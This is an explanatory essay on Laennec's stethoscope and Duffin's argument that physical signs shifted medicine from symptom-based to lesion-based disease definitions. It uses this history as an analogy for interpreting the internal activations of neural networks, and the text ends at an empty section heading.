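# The stethoscope as a model for looking inside AI systems: from symptoms to internal mechanisms

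## Symptoms, lesions and neural networks: the basic ideas

The stethoscope is an instrument for listening to sounds inside the body, mostly those of the heart and lungs. The French physician René Laennec invented it in 1816, when doctors still named most diseases after the symptoms patients reported. Over the following decades, doctors moved towards naming diseases after changes inside the body, though historians disagree about how much the stethoscope contributed to that shift. Researchers in artificial intelligence now face a problem that looks similar. They can observe what a model does and record the numbers it computes along the way. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it.

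### A consultation in 1800

A doctor in 1800 would probably have visited the patient at home, asked many questions, taken notes and perhaps felt the pulse. Jacalyn Duffin, a haematologist and historian of medicine, told the podcast 99% Invisible that doctors asked how long the trouble had lasted, how it had changed, and what made it better or worse. The answers were nearly all the doctor had to go on. A symptom is something the patient feels and reports, such as pain, breathlessness or a racing heart.

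Eighteenth-century doctors could diagnose patients by letter, without physically examining them. William Cullen (1710–1790), the leading medical lecturer of his day, ran a large practice by post from Edinburgh, answering letters each morning before he went out to see his patients in the city. He kept the letters and his replies, over five thousand items in all. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh's *The Cullen Project* explains that because travel was hard, physical examination crude and laboratory medicine non-existent, doctors thought a fair description of a patient's complaints was enough to make a tentative diagnosis and start treatment. Synapsis' *Health by Post* (2020) describes the interview, by letter or face to face, as a crucial step in diagnosis throughout the long eighteenth century.

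When doctors had only the patient's story to go on, they more or less defined a disease by its symptoms. Duffin gives the example of fever. A doctor today looks for the infection behind a fever, but in 1800 fever was itself a diagnosis, with many kinds. Shortness of breath, called dyspnoea, was also a diagnosis.

Nosologists, who classified diseases, took botany as their model. The French physician François Boissier de Sauvages sorted diseases into 10 classes, 295 genera and 2,400 species in *Nosologia methodica sistens morborum classes, genera et species* (1763). Cullen's shorter system, *A Synopsis of Methodical Nosology*, defined dyspnoea (genus 56) as constant difficulty in breathing, with a feeling of fullness in the chest and a frequent cough throughout. It listed asthma (genus 55) as a separate disease because the difficulty comes in attacks, with tightness and a noisy hiss. Neither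 definition mentions the state of the lungs. Cullen's *Nosology* was still current enough for an English edition to come out in Edinburgh in 1800.

Cullen did not, however, count every symptom as a disease. He removed hiccups, snoring and itching from Sauvages's list, since otherwise there would be as many diseases as symptoms, and he listed separately the breathlessness that merely accompanied some other disorder. He also preferred signs that the physician could observe to those that only the patient could feel, which he thought unreliable. "Symptom-based" is therefore a slightly loose description of what he did, but he did leave out the inside of the body, writing that he had "rejected any conjectures about the internal state of the body".

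Cullen's entry on palpitation shows the drawback. Sauvages had distinguished palpitations by their cause, such as a swollen heart, a heart turned partly to bone or a narrowed aorta. Cullen combined nine of these types into one species. He did not deny that the causes differed, but he knew of no way to tell them apart from outside the body, and a distinction that doctors could not draw at the bedside was of little use in a manual for them.

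This restraint also had a philosophical basis. *Eighteenth-Century Nosology and Its Survivors* traces it to the English physician Thomas Sydenham and his friend, the philosopher John Locke, who both thought the hidden workings of the body were beyond human understanding. Locke thought even dissection did not help, because cutting an organ open only exposes another surface. Too many physicians had built systems on imagined causes and cured nobody with them. Describing diseases carefully from the outside at least gave doctors a common language. Psychiatrists, who know the causes of few of the disorders they treat, kept classifying them in much this way long after the rest of medicine had stopped.

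### The dead and the living

Some physicians did look inside the body, after death. Pathological anatomy is the study of disease through the changes found in corpses. A lesion is a physical change in an organ or tissue that goes with a disease, such as a hardened heart valve. By 1800 the field had more than a century of observations, including the major survey that Giambattista Morgagni of Padua published in 1761. Yet it remained "an almost separate science" from bedside medicine, according to Duffin's *The Cardiology of R. T. H. Laennec* (1989).

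She gives the objections that kept it there. Doctors observed symptoms in living patients but found lesions in cadavers, where death itself might have produced them. Even a lesion that did go with the disease was no help if the doctor could find it only at the autopsy. If the doctor could detect it earlier, there was still no way to treat it. The physician's task was to relieve suffering, and no one hoped to repair a heart valve. Clinical and pathological skills were also divided. Antoine Portal, a French anatomist of the time, complained that clinicians were poor pathologists and pathologists poor clinicians.

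The word "sign" changed meaning across this divide. Around 1800, Duffin explains, a sign was usually a symptom from which the physician could infer the name of the disease or its likely outcome. It rarely pointed to a lesion. In the sense relevant to AI, a sign is something the examiner observes and takes as evidence of a hidden condition. A few such signs existed before the stethoscope. Jean-Nicolas Corvisart, Laennec's teacher, linked a vibration he could feel on the chest with his fingertips to a narrowed heart valve. British physicians linked a particular chest pain, angina, to hardened arteries of the heart, though not everyone agreed. But these were exceptions. Matthew Baillie, who wrote a standard work on the anatomy of disease in 1793, admitted that no observation yet allowed a practitioner even to guess which set of valves was diseased.

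The idea that a disease might have a place in the body goes back to antiquity. Wilson (2000), in *On the History of Disease-Concepts*, traced pleurisy through two thousand years of medical writing. The Hippocratic writers defined it as a pain in the side, with fever and cough. Later ancient physicians located it in the membrane that lines the ribs, and Galen added a hard pulse as a sign. The Renaissance anatomist Andreas Vesalius went back to defining it as pain in the side. Morgagni also started from the symptoms, but deliberately, so that dissection could settle where the disease lay. He concluded that pleurisy and inflammation of the lungs were one disease. Wilson had expected to find a single change from symptoms to anatomy in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century, but found that one had occurred in antiquity and had not lasted. The main thing doctors lacked in 1800 was therefore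 a way to find the lesion while the patient was alive.

### What a neural network is

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations arranged in layers. A computer first turns the input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers. The first layer transforms that list into a new list, the second layer transforms the new list, and so on. The computer then turns the last layer's list into an output. In a chatbot, the output is the next piece of text, and the whole calculation runs again for the piece after that.

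Each step is simple. A unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a stored number, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, for example "if the total is negative, pass on zero". With two incoming numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the unit computes

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

The stored numbers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights, and the result *a* is an activation. If the weights are 0.5 and 1, inputs of 2 and 3 give an activation of 4. With the same weights, inputs of 2 and −3 give a total of −2 and an activation of 0. The network keeps its weights from training and uses them to compute activations at each layer for each input. A large model has billions of weights.

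Training sets a neural network's weights; no engineer chooses them. The weights start out more or less random. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers design this procedure, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from AI companies, universities and research groups, points out that they do not design the resulting network and in almost all cases do not understand it.

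A doctor in 1800 had no access to the inside of a living chest, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can print out every weight and activation. The difficulty is interpreting these numbers, which come without labels. Researchers can't simply go through the units one at a time and assign each a function, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

### Judging by outputs and judging by activations

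The usual way to examine a model is behavioural testing, in which a tester gives it many inputs and judges the outputs without looking at the computation in between. This is useful because outputs are what users receive and where most harm would appear, and because a tester can run the same questions on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. But no tester can try every input, and a right answer does not show how the model arrived at it.

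Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would look competent on ordinary holiday photographs. Behavioural testing might well expose the shortcut, but only if the tester thought of showing the model, say, a fish in open water. An examiner could also find the shortcut in the model's activations, if some pattern there appears whenever the picture contains fingers and the classification "fish" depends on that pattern. The examiner would not need to guess which photograph would make the model fail. Researchers have several tools for this, including the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations.

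An unexpected mechanism inside a network is not always a fault, so finding one is not the same as finding a lesion. Sharkey and colleagues also describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People do this by adding and carrying. The network had learned a different but valid method that uses Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

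In the medical analogy, a model's visible outputs correspond to symptoms, an informative pattern in its activations to a sign, and the internal cause of a fault to a lesion. The analogy is loose because a symptom is something a patient feels, and calling an output a symptom assumes nothing about whether a model feels anything. A model's written explanation of its own behaviour is also an output, so a tester has to judge it along with the rest.

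### Counting a test's mistakes

A stethoscope, a blood test and a probe can each miss a condition that is present or indicate one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. The tutorial *Biostatistics* gives an example in which Remein and Wilkerson tried an older blood-sugar test on 70 people with diabetes and 510 presumably healthy people.

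| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 56 | 49 |
| Test negative | 14 | 461 |
| Total | 70 | 510 |

The sensitivity is 56 out of 70, or 80%. The specificity is 461 out of 510, or about 90%.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, since a test that calls everybody ill has perfect sensitivity. Where the result is a number, the examiner must also pick a cut-off, and moving it usually improves one figure and worsens the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a measure used to decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. At a low cut-off, it caught 98% of the significant cancers but cleared only 16% of the men without one. At a cut-off nearly twice as high, it caught 72% and cleared 57%.

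A positive result is even less reliable when the condition is rare. If doctors gave the blood-sugar test to 10,000 people, 100 of whom had diabetes, it would catch 80 of the cases but also raise about 950 false alarms, so fewer than one in twelve positive results would be right. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a rare fault in an AI model, even with a fairly good test.

Both figures also require an independent way to know the truth. Monaghan and colleagues use the biopsy result, and Laennec used the autopsy. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent, although researchers can deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether a tool finds it.

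Doctors could observe symptoms in patients and lesions in corpses, and the stethoscope eventually helped them connect the two. Can AI researchers learn how to examine models from the way medicine moved from symptoms to internal causes, or can they only borrow its vocabulary?

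## How Laennec turned chest sounds into signs of disease

### A roll of paper

In *De l'auscultation médiate*, his 1819 treatise on diagnosing diseases of the lungs and heart, Laennec described how he made the first stethoscope. In 1816 a young woman consulted him with the general symptoms of heart disease. He felt her chest and tried percussion, tapping it to judge whether it sounded hollow or dull, but learned little because she was stout. Her age and sex ruled out putting his ear directly to her chest, as he sometimes did with patients. He remembered that a person with an ear against one end of a beam can clearly hear a pin scratching the other end. He rolled a sheaf of paper tightly, set one end over her heart and listened at the other, and he heard the heartbeat more distinctly than he ever had with his bare ear.

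Laennec had other reasons besides modesty to dislike putting his ear directly to a patient's chest. It was uncomfortable for both doctor and patient, and a woman's breasts could get in the way. The essay *Tenuous Tether* (2016) quotes an English version of his objections, in which he also calls the practice "disgusting" with the sort of people found in hospitals. Percussion had limits too, even with thinner patients. Mendes (2012), in *L'invention du stéthoscope, jalon essentiel de la cardiologie*, quotes his warning that a dull sound low on the right side was ambiguous (the liver lies there, and sounds dull in healthy people). Even a slight deformity of the chest could mislead the doctor. He still used percussion, and several of his best diagnoses depended on comparing its results with what he heard.

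In a better-known version of the story, Laennec crosses the courtyard of the Louvre on his way to the patient and sees children listening to sounds through the beams. This version comes from a younger colleague, Jacques-Alexandre Le Jumeau de Kergaradec, who told it in 1868. He said he had heard it from Laennec himself, but he had left it out of his 1826 obituary of Laennec. Duffin's chapter in Éditions BHMS's *Tiré-à-part* (2026) finds the story plausible because builders were working on the palace at the time, but it is late and second-hand. Laennec's own account is vague. He never named the woman, and he first dated the event "towards the end" of 1816 but later dropped that detail. The earliest published case that mentions listening through an instrument is of a chambermaid, Marie-Mélanie Basset, whom he examined on 8 March 1817.

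### The wooden cylinder

Laennec made his first instruments from paper notebooks, which he rolled up and bound with gummed paper into a cylinder about 30 centimetres long and three thick. The hole down the middle was an accident, according to Cammann's *An Historic Sketch of the Stethoscope* (1886), because paper rolled this way always leaves a gap. Laennec tried to close it, then noticed that he could study the voice better with it open. He preferred a solid cylinder for the heart, but did best with a hollow one for breathing, which widened like a funnel where it touched the patient.

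Laennec put a lathe in his apartment and tried other materials. Metal and glass were heavy and unpleasantly cold. He found that materials of middling density, such as paper, wood and cane, carried sound better than the densest ones. By February 1818 he was using a wooden cylinder about a foot long and an inch and a half across, with a bore of about six millimetres and a funnel at one end. It unscrewed in the middle so that he could carry it more easily. Before the treatise came out, he added a stopper that filled the funnel and had a small metal tube through it. The English physician Charles Scudamore, who learned the method from Laennec in Paris, wrote in his 1826 *Observations on M. Laennec's method of forming a diagnosis* that the examiner took the stopper out to listen to breathing and put it in for the heart or the voice.

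Mendes uses Laennec's treatise to show that the cylinder's dimensions were a compromise. A wider cylinder would not sit flat on every part of the chest, a longer one was hard to hold in place, and a shorter one forced the doctor into an awkward posture. Laennec called it "the cylinder" and saw no need for another name. But he disliked the names other people gave it, including "sonometer" and "thoraciloque", enough to propose "stethoscope", from the Greek for chest and for examining. His publishers sold the instrument with the treatise for two or three francs extra.

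### How sound gets out of the chest

Air rushing through the windpipe and the large airways, called bronchi, swirls and makes noise. The tiny air sacs in the surrounding lung absorb and scatter much of that noise, especially the higher tones, so only a soft rustle reaches the skin over most of a healthy lung. The voice also travels down the windpipe, and the air sacs muffle it to a mumble. Disease can add new sounds, as when air bubbles through fluid, snaps open small airways or whistles through narrow ones. It can also change how well the chest carries the normal sounds of breath and voice.

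Sound crosses badly between air and anything much denser. The loss depends on each material's impedance, *Z*, which is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When a sound wave meets a flat boundary head-on, the share of its energy that gets across is

*T* = 4*Z*₁*Z*₂ / (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂)²

Air has an acoustic impedance of roughly 400 in standard units, while water, which is close to most body tissue, has an impedance of about 1.5 million. The fraction of sound energy that crosses between them, *T*, is therefore about 0.001. Healthy lung is full of boundaries between air and tissue. If the air sacs fill up and the lung turns solid, many of these boundaries disappear and the voice may reach the chest wall more clearly. An empty cavity that opens into a bronchus lets the voice travel through air nearly all the way to the surface. A layer of fluid around the lung tends to muffle low tones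 more than high ones.

The tube collects sound from a small patch of skin, keeps it from spreading into the room, and shuts out some of the noise from elsewhere, but it adds no energy to the sound. Scudamore thought a beginner would hear breathing more fully with the bare ear, which covers more of the chest, but he found this "much less analytical". Laennec was first surprised by how clearly he could hear the heartbeat, but for the lungs the tube's greater advantage was probably that it let him tell exactly where a sound came from. Learning to use it took practice. For two days Scudamore often could not make out the ordinary murmur of breathing, and he nearly gave up.

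### From the bedside to the autopsy

Laennec could not tell what caused a new sound just by hearing it. He worked at the Necker hospital in Paris, where many patients had chest diseases and many died of them, and he built his method around these cases.

Laennec and his students examined patients on admission and often afterward, in some cases every day. They named the sounds they heard, inventing words where French had none, and noted in Latin what they heard and where. When they found something unexpected, they asked other doctors to listen. If the patient died, they first repeated on the body any test that did not need a living patient, such as percussion. They then examined the head, chest and abdomen, always in that order, often with witnesses present. A student wrote up the case in French on the right-hand side of the page, and Laennec sometimes added comments on the left. Once he had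 found a sound and a lesion together, he began using the sound to predict the lesion in living patients, and he tested these predictions with further autopsies.

One of Laennec's patients, J. M. Potu, was a 30-year-old former soldier who worked as a porter. He entered the hospital on 3 November 1817 with a cough, fever and shortness of breath. His chest sounded a little dull at the upper right, and his voice came through the cylinder oddly there, though the team was unsure of this. They diagnosed consumption, also called phthisis and now known as tuberculosis of the lungs. On 18 November they heard a metallic tinkling that they could not interpret.

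In January Potu told Rault, a student of Laennec's, that he seemed to hear liquid knocking in his chest when he turned over. Laennec sat him up and shook him by the shoulder. Everyone could hear a splash like that of a half-full bottle, but with the bare ear it was hard to tell which side it came from. Through the cylinder, Laennec heard it only on the right. A surgeon drained two pounds of pus mixed with air bubbles, which relieved Potu for a few days. Potu died on 26 February. Laennec had the body shaken, with the same result, and the autopsy showed a litre of fluid on the right side, a collapsed lung and tubercles, the small lumps typical of consumption.

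The Hippocratic writers knew about this splash, but they missed what Laennec worked out, that fluid makes no sound when shaken unless there is air with it. Within a year or so he had correctly predicted the splash in at least three patients before anyone shook them. The discovery began with something the patient felt and reported. Duffin thinks the doctors could not have made it without Potu, who followed the research on his own chest with interest.

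The procedure sometimes failed. In June 1817 Laennec examined the writer Madame de Staël with a paper cone and believed he heard fluid moving in her chest. She died the next month, and the post-mortem showed none. Basset, the chambermaid, turned out to have lungs swollen with fluid, a condition called pulmonary oedema, and nothing in the record suggests that anybody had suspected it. Laennec then looked for a sound that would reveal this condition in living patients, and reported a faint crackling. But in all three cases he published, as Duffin points out in a chapter for Éditions BHMS, the important finding came at the autopsy.

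An autopsy tests a prediction severely, but only when the patient dies. Marie-Magdeleine Grigy was one of the first patients in whom Laennec's team heard what he later called egophony. She survived, so they had to learn what the sound meant from other patients. The 1819 treatise contains 37 detailed cases of patients examined with the stethoscope, and Laennec chose which cases to include. They show that he could make striking predictions. But we can't calculate the sensitivity or specificity of his signs from them, because that would also require records of the patients he misjudged and of healthy people.

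### The signs of the lungs

Laennec first studied normal breathing so that he could recognize abnormal sounds. He distinguished the harsher sound of air in the windpipe and large bronchi from the murmur of the air sacs. Children's breathing was louder than adults'. He called it "puerile", and an adult who breathed that way was probably ill.

Laennec used the word *rale* for the extra noises that accompany breathing in many illnesses, and he distinguished crackling, gurgling, whistling, snoring and cavernous rales. At the bedside he used the Latin *rhonchus* instead, since the French word might frighten patients, and the two sets of names have confused English-speaking doctors ever since. He tried to tie each rale to a disease, with mixed results. The fine distinctions between rales added little for catarrh, an inflammation of the airways that doctors were already classifying by the patient's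 phlegm, and early reviewers found these chapters hard to get through.

His most useful signs often combined two observations:

| Sign | What the examiner hears | What Laennec tied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Crackling rale | Fine crackles with each breath | First stage of pneumonia; when fainter, pulmonary oedema |
| Missing breath sounds, dull percussion | Little or nothing through the cylinder | Second stage of pneumonia, when the lung is solid |
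| Weak breath sounds, very hollow percussion | Much less breathing than the hollow note would suggest | Emphysema, in which the air sacs break down into larger spaces |
| Pectoriloquy | The patient's voice seems to come straight out of the chest | A cavity in the lung |
| Egophony | A nasal, quavering voice | Pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung |
| Metallic tinkling | A small bell at the end of its ringing | Air and a little fluid around the lung, or a very large cavity |

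Doctors could already recognise pneumonia fairly well without a stethoscope, but only an autopsy could show which stage it had reached. The stethoscope let them follow the disease in a living patient. In the first stage, percussion was unreliable, but doctors could hear crackles. In the second, they could no longer hear breathing, and as the patient recovered they heard a "returning" rale.

Emphysema is a better case for the stethoscope. Laennec had thought it rare. In July 1818 he predicted it in a 37-year-old peasant named Cocard, whom doctors had taken for a heart patient, and the autopsy that October confirmed it. After that he found emphysema so often that he began to doubt what he heard. He therefore held back from diagnosing it in Jeanne Jolivet, a chambermaid with many of the signs, but her autopsy showed that she had it.

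Metallic tinkling could indicate either of two lesions, so Laennec needed other evidence to choose between them. A 40-year-old woman whom the treatise calls Madame N*** had tinkling and pectoriloquy on the left side in February 1818, and fluid splashed when she coughed. But when the doctors shook her, as they had shaken Potu, they heard nothing. Laennec concluded that a large cavity in the middle of the lung contained a small amount of fluid. She died five days later, and the autopsy confirmed his conclusion.

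### A voice from the chest

Pectoriloquy, which means "speaking from the chest", was the sign that convinced Laennec his cylinder was important. He first noticed it in the summer of 1817, in a woman of 28 with a fever and a cough. When she spoke while he held the cylinder under the middle of her right collarbone, her voice seemed to come directly out of her chest and up the central canal. He heard this only over a patch two or three centimetres across. He might well have heard a louder voice with his bare ear, but he would have had trouble telling where on her chest it stopped.

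Laennec did not know what caused the sound, so he listened to the voices of most of the patients in the hospital, whatever illness they had, and found about twenty more with it. Most had advanced consumption, but two had no other symptom.

Laennec knew from his autopsies that tubercles in a consumptive lung can soften and drain away, leaving a hole. He guessed that the voice was coming through such holes. This made physical sense, since air in a cavity connected to a bronchus is continuous with the air in the windpipe. It also explained why the patch was so small. As patients died, he compared the spot he had marked on the chest with the location of the cavity, and was soon satisfied that they agreed. No record of that first patient survives, so this part of the story depends on Laennec's own account.

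Scudamore describes an autopsy from a few years later. Laennec had written in a patient's notes that ulceration affected only the upper part of one lung. After the patient died, the doctors took out the lungs and found no ulcer. Laennec looked more closely and found a small piece of the upper lobe still in the chest. When they removed it, they found the ulcer where he had predicted. Scudamore took this as proof, and the prediction was impressive. But Laennec searched again because the first result went against him. If he had predicted healthy lungs and the removed lungs had looked healthy, he would have had little reason to look for the missing piece.

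In February 1818 Laennec presented the stethoscope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris and devoted half of his paper to pectoriloquy. He called it a true pathognomonic sign of consumption, meaning that it was enough by itself to identify the disease. He said it sometimes appeared long before any other sign and was the only one a doctor could regard as certain. He repeated the passage word for word in his treatise the next year, but John Forbes's English translation, *A treatise on the diseases of the chest* (1821), omits it. By 1819 Laennec was using "pectoriloquy" and "cavity" almost as synonyms, and in some case notes he wrote the name of a sound in place of the diagnosis.

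### One sound, several lesions

Laennec's claim required that cavities produce pectoriloquy (sensitivity) and that nothing else does (specificity). His early autopsies had mostly supported the first. He had started from patients with the sound, most of whom plainly had consumption, and found cavities in those who died. In a hospital full of consumptives, he would often have found cavities even if other lesions could occasionally make the same sound.

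One of those other lesions had already appeared in December 1817, when a woman of 50 died at the Necker with dilated bronchi, airways that had stretched permanently wide. This condition, now called bronchiectasis, was barely known then, and she may have been the only such patient Laennec had met since he began using the cylinder. Duffin writes that he then began to suspect the condition could cause pectoriloquy. Yet two months later he told the Academy that the sign was certain. He could easily have thought one odd case a weak reason to give up a rule that had worked in so many others. But physics would predict this exception, because a wide bronchus is an air-filled space connected to the windpipe and so sounds like a cavity to someone listening outside.

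Rault, the student who had reported Potu's splash, tried to defend the rule in his thesis of June 1819. He agreed that the voice was louder and more resonant over dilated bronchi but argued that this was not genuine pectoriloquy, while admitting that an untrained ear might miss the difference. Another student, Victor Collin, made the rule harder to defend in 1823 when he reported pectoriloquy over lungs in the second stage of pneumonia, where the tissue was solid rather than hollow.

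Laennec gave the sound over solid lung a name of its own, bronchophony, meaning roughly "voice of the bronchi". It appears with several examples in the second edition, Laennec's *Traité de l'auscultation médiate et des maladies des poumons et du coeur* (1826), which its title page describes as entirely recast. He had done something similar with egophony, which he had long confused with pectoriloquy before separating it in early 1819. (Doctors went on arguing about egophony, and his readings of the heart contained worse mistakes.)

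Dividing one sign into two is fine if the examiner can hear the difference before the autopsy. Otherwise the new name just records what the autopsy found, and an examiner can keep a rule of one sign for one lesion despite any number of exceptions. The surviving papers contain examples of both. In March 1819 Laennec revised the diagnosis of a living patient, Jean Edmé, after hearing a clear quaver that had not been there two weeks earlier. But he also added egophony to the notes of Jacques Dumesnil, a shawl-maker, after the autopsy had shown a little fluid around the lungs.

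Laennec knew that expectation affected what he heard, at least sometimes. He admitted that he would have recognised egophony in two earlier patients if he had been looking for it. But he remembered no egophony among the many people with pneumonia he had treated in the winter of 1816–17. He concluded that the sound had been absent, because one so striking could hardly have escaped him.

Pectoriloquy was a reliable sign that the voice had a good path from the windpipe to one spot on the chest wall. A tuberculous cavity provides such a path, but so can a stretched bronchus or a solid lung. To tell these apart, a doctor in 1826 still had to tap the chest, listen to the breathing, and ask how long the patient had been ill.

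## Duffin's argument that the stethoscope changed what counts as a disease

Laennec's signs helped doctors diagnose chest diseases. Jacalyn Duffin argues that they also helped change what doctors meant by a disease. The comparison with AI is about redefining faults as well as finding them sooner, so it depends mostly on this larger claim. Duffin has made the argument in her 1989 paper on Laennec's cardiology, in her biography *To See with a Better Eye* (Princeton University Press, 1998), and in interviews since.

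Duffin words her argument more strongly in some places than in others. In the 1989 paper, she writes that the stethoscope "cleared the way" for doctors to think of all diseases as changes in the body. In her encyclopedia entry *Laennec, René*, she writes that listening to the chest "supported a paradigm shift". She told 99% Invisible that diseases "went from being constellations of symptoms" to being alterations that the doctor detects. A listener could easily take this to mean that the instrument caused the change. In writing, she claims more carefully that the stethoscope made the change possible and encouraged it.

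### The argument step by step

Duffin does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. In 1800, doctors at the bedside defined diseases by their symptoms.
2. Pathologists had been describing lesions for more than a century, but doctors had three reasons not to use them as diagnoses. Death itself might have produced the lesions, nobody could find them before death, and nobody could do anything about them.
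3. With the stethoscope, doctors could find lesions in living patients. They could do this in the lungs, where many of the common diseases of the time occurred.
4. A lesion that a doctor can find during life can serve as the diagnosis.
5. So doctors could start to define lung diseases by their lesions, and then other diseases in the same way.

Some doctors had moved away from symptoms before 1816. Corvisart arranged his 1806 book on heart disease mostly by the part of the heart affected, and Duffin describes "a certain rapprochement" between bedside medicine and pathology in those years. She also writes that nobody could take an interest in the physical diagnosis of heart disease until doctors thought of diseases as physical changes. Laennec made his first stethoscope, a roll of paper, to examine a heart. By her reasoning, he already thought of diseases that way, but he and Corvisart lacked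 enough reliable signs of those changes.

Duffin's argument is weakest where it moves from lung diseases to all diseases, since a stethoscope is little help with a brain tumour or a diseased kidney. Her encyclopedia entry explicitly extends the change to all diseases. *A History of the Improvements Which Practical Medicine Has Derived from Auscultation*, an essay that won a prize from the Medical Society of Bordeaux in 1839, credits Laennec with seeing the germ of a revolution in diagnosis, but only "so far as thoracic diseases were concerned". If the stethoscope changed how doctors thought about other diseases, it did so by serving as an example. Duffin told 99% Invisible that Laennec's colleagues came to expect that an anatomical change would eventually be found behind every disease.

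### Lesions in people who were still alive

A single autopsy cannot show whether a lesion was there before death. But if a doctor hears a voice coming from one spot on a patient's chest, and months later finds a hole under that spot at autopsy, death probably didn't cause the hole. Death is even less likely to be the cause of a lesion that goes away, as in pneumonia, where Laennec could hear a lung fill up and then clear as the patient recovered. In Potu's case, the surgeon drained pus from his chest twelve days before he died.

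Most of Laennec's sounds also required a living patient, because the patient had to breathe or speak to produce them. Duffin uses this to answer historians who think Laennec cared too much about the anatomy of corpses and too little about how the living body works.

This evidence weakened the first objection a good deal, at least for lesions that make a distinctive sound. But a lesion can be present during life and still be only a by-product of the disease. In the heart, Laennec looked mainly for thickened or stretched muscle, since these were the most obvious changes at autopsy. Duffin points out that they are very rarely the original trouble. They usually follow from something else, such as a damaged valve, lung disease or years of high blood pressure. Doctors in the 1820s could not detect high blood pressure at the bedside, and an autopsy cannot show it directly. An autopsy could therefore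 confirm the lesion Laennec had predicted without showing that it caused the disease.

### An examination that did not kill

Laennec best answered the second objection, that nobody could find the lesion until the patient was dead. Duffin described the stethoscope to 99% Invisible as "a way of practicing the autopsy before the patient became a cadaver". An autopsy gives a far clearer view than a stethoscope, but it comes too late to help the patient. Listening was painless and worked through light clothing, and Laennec could repeat it every day. He used it on paying patients as well as the hospital poor.

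Repeated examination with the stethoscope changed what a diagnosis could describe. In her chapter for Éditions BHMS, Duffin writes that pneumonia, once either a set of symptoms or a fixed finding at autopsy, became a process that doctors could track in a living patient.

The stethoscope also made the older autopsy records useful. Laennec took the stages of pneumonia from earlier pathologists, whom he hardly ever cited apart from his late friend Bayle, and matched sounds to them. Once a sound is matched to a known state of the lung, a doctor who hears it can draw on everything pathologists have written about that state, including what usually comes next. Bayle's own book on consumption contained five cases of pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, and in all five the doctors had recognised it only at the autopsy. Laennec, who admired Bayle's skill, argued that recognising the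 condition from symptoms and percussion alone was "morally impossible". The metallic tinkling heard through the stethoscope let doctors suspect it while the patient was alive.

Laennec was much less successful with the heart. Of the fifty case histories in the 1819 treatise, Duffin counts only six that concern the heart and great vessels, and in only two of these did Laennec compare what he had heard with the autopsy findings. The 1826 edition also has six, none of them new. Doctors could therefore use the stethoscope to answer the second objection for several important lung diseases, but for the heart they mostly had only a reason to hope.

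### Lesions that nobody could repair

The third objection was that finding a lesion did the patient no good. The one real exception was when fluid had collected around a lung, because doctors could use the stethoscope to decide where to put a needle or a knife. Laennec often cited this to his critics in the 1820s, but the results were poor. One patient, Potu, felt better for a few days. A year later Laennec asked his student Rault to operate on Pierre Moineau, a shoemaker of 22 who was already close to death. No pus came out, and Moineau died four hours later. The autopsy showed the cut was in the right place. Laennec left Rault's name out of the published case, explaining that the public always blames the surgeon.

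Doctors treated heart lesions but did not expect to cure them. Laennec recommended bleeding, and he thought the stethoscope would help doctors judge its effect because bleeding altered the heart sounds. He later added digitalis, a drug from the foxglove, though he doubted that it worked. Duffin mentions a 24-year-old patient, Marianne Viccia, whose nausea and vomiting stopped when the doctors withdrew the drug and returned when they restarted it. Ten years after the treatise, *Laennec on Diseases of the Chest* (1829), a review, still referred to the "known irremediable character" of most heart lesions.

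Duffin's argument does not strictly need an answer to this objection. To define a disease by its lesion, doctors have to be able to find the lesion, but not to repair it. Still, if the lack of a remedy was a good reason to ignore lesions in 1800, the stethoscope alone cannot explain why so many doctors had stopped treating it as one by the 1820s, when the remedies were hardly better. Presumably some doctors already wanted to know what was happening inside their patients, even if they couldn't treat it.

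### What happened to dyspnoea

Dyspnoea, or shortness of breath, shows what redefining a disease meant in practice. By Cullen's definition, three patients who had been constantly short of breath for months, with a cough and a feeling of fullness in the chest, could all have the same disease, dyspnoea. A doctor trained by Laennec would tap and listen to each patient's chest, and might reach three different diagnoses. If the first patient's chest sounds unusually hollow but the doctor hears very little breathing through the stethoscope, that suggests emphysema. If the second patient's chest sounds dull and the voice quavers, there is probably fluid around the lung. If the third has faint crackles, the lung itself might be swollen with fluid.

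Doctors at the time saw the advantage. A reviewer of *De l'Auscultation mediate* complained in January 1820 that cough, shortness of breath and phlegm accompany "the most opposite diseases" of the chest and so are of little use in diagnosis. The narrator of 99% Invisible explains that after Laennec, shortness of breath became a symptom of various heart and lung problems, and doctors coined anatomical names such as bronchitis, an inflammation of the airways.

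The change was not quite as sharp as this suggests. Cullen had already distinguished breathlessness that merely accompanied another disorder, and Corvisart had listed dyspnoea among the signs of heart disease ten years before the stethoscope. The new instrument let doctors routinely treat breathlessness as a sign of another disorder, as Cullen and Corvisart had done when they happened to know what the disorder was. Doctors could also correct one another. They first took the peasant Cocard for a heart patient, but concluded after the autopsy that the original problem was in his lungs and had damaged his heart.

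The new kind of diagnosis was also easier to get wrong. If a doctor calls a breathless patient's disease dyspnoea, an autopsy can do little to contradict him. But a diagnosis that names a lesion predicts what the autopsy will find. In October 1819 a medical student, probably Laennec's cousin Mériadec, examined a feverish man of 65 at another Paris hospital and announced that he had pleurisy on both sides and a weak heart. The autopsy confirmed the pleurisy, but it also showed pneumonia, which the student had missed, and a heart with walls up to an inch and a quarter thick. He wrote that the double error was "all the more humiliating" because he had made it in front of two other people. Duffin adds that Laennec's book would have prevented the error about the heart, since it listed soft heart sounds as a sign of thickened muscle.

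### Being ill without feeling ill

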